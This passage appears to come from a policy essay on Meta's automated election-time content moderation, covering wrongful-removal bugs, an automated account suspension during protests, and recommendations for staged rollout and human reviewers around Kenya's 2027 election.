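Before an election, Meta could run a new model alongside its human reviewers and compare their decisions, without letting the model remove anything. After the vote, it could hand over decisions to the model in stages, starting with spam and nudity and ending with incitement. A bug at the end of 2025 more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what it called "a very brief period". If a similar bug occurred in the last two days of a campaign, even a quick fix might come too late.

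Other automated systems need the same caution. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed the October 17 suspension of the No Kings movement's Instagram account on unusually high rates of activity, then said the next day that its network security systems had detected an outside AI tool. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but its administrators couldn't access it for several hours. Any system that treats a burst of posting as suspicious is likely to flag legitimate accounts on a day of mass protest or voting.

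Wallace also cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which called reliance on automated and crowdsourced oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition". Kenya's 2027 general election will be an early test of this approach in Swahili and the smaller languages that people mix with it. Meta has time to publish its results for those languages before then. It should also keep its Kenyan reviewers for several weeks after the vote, because the violence of 2007–08 began after polling day.
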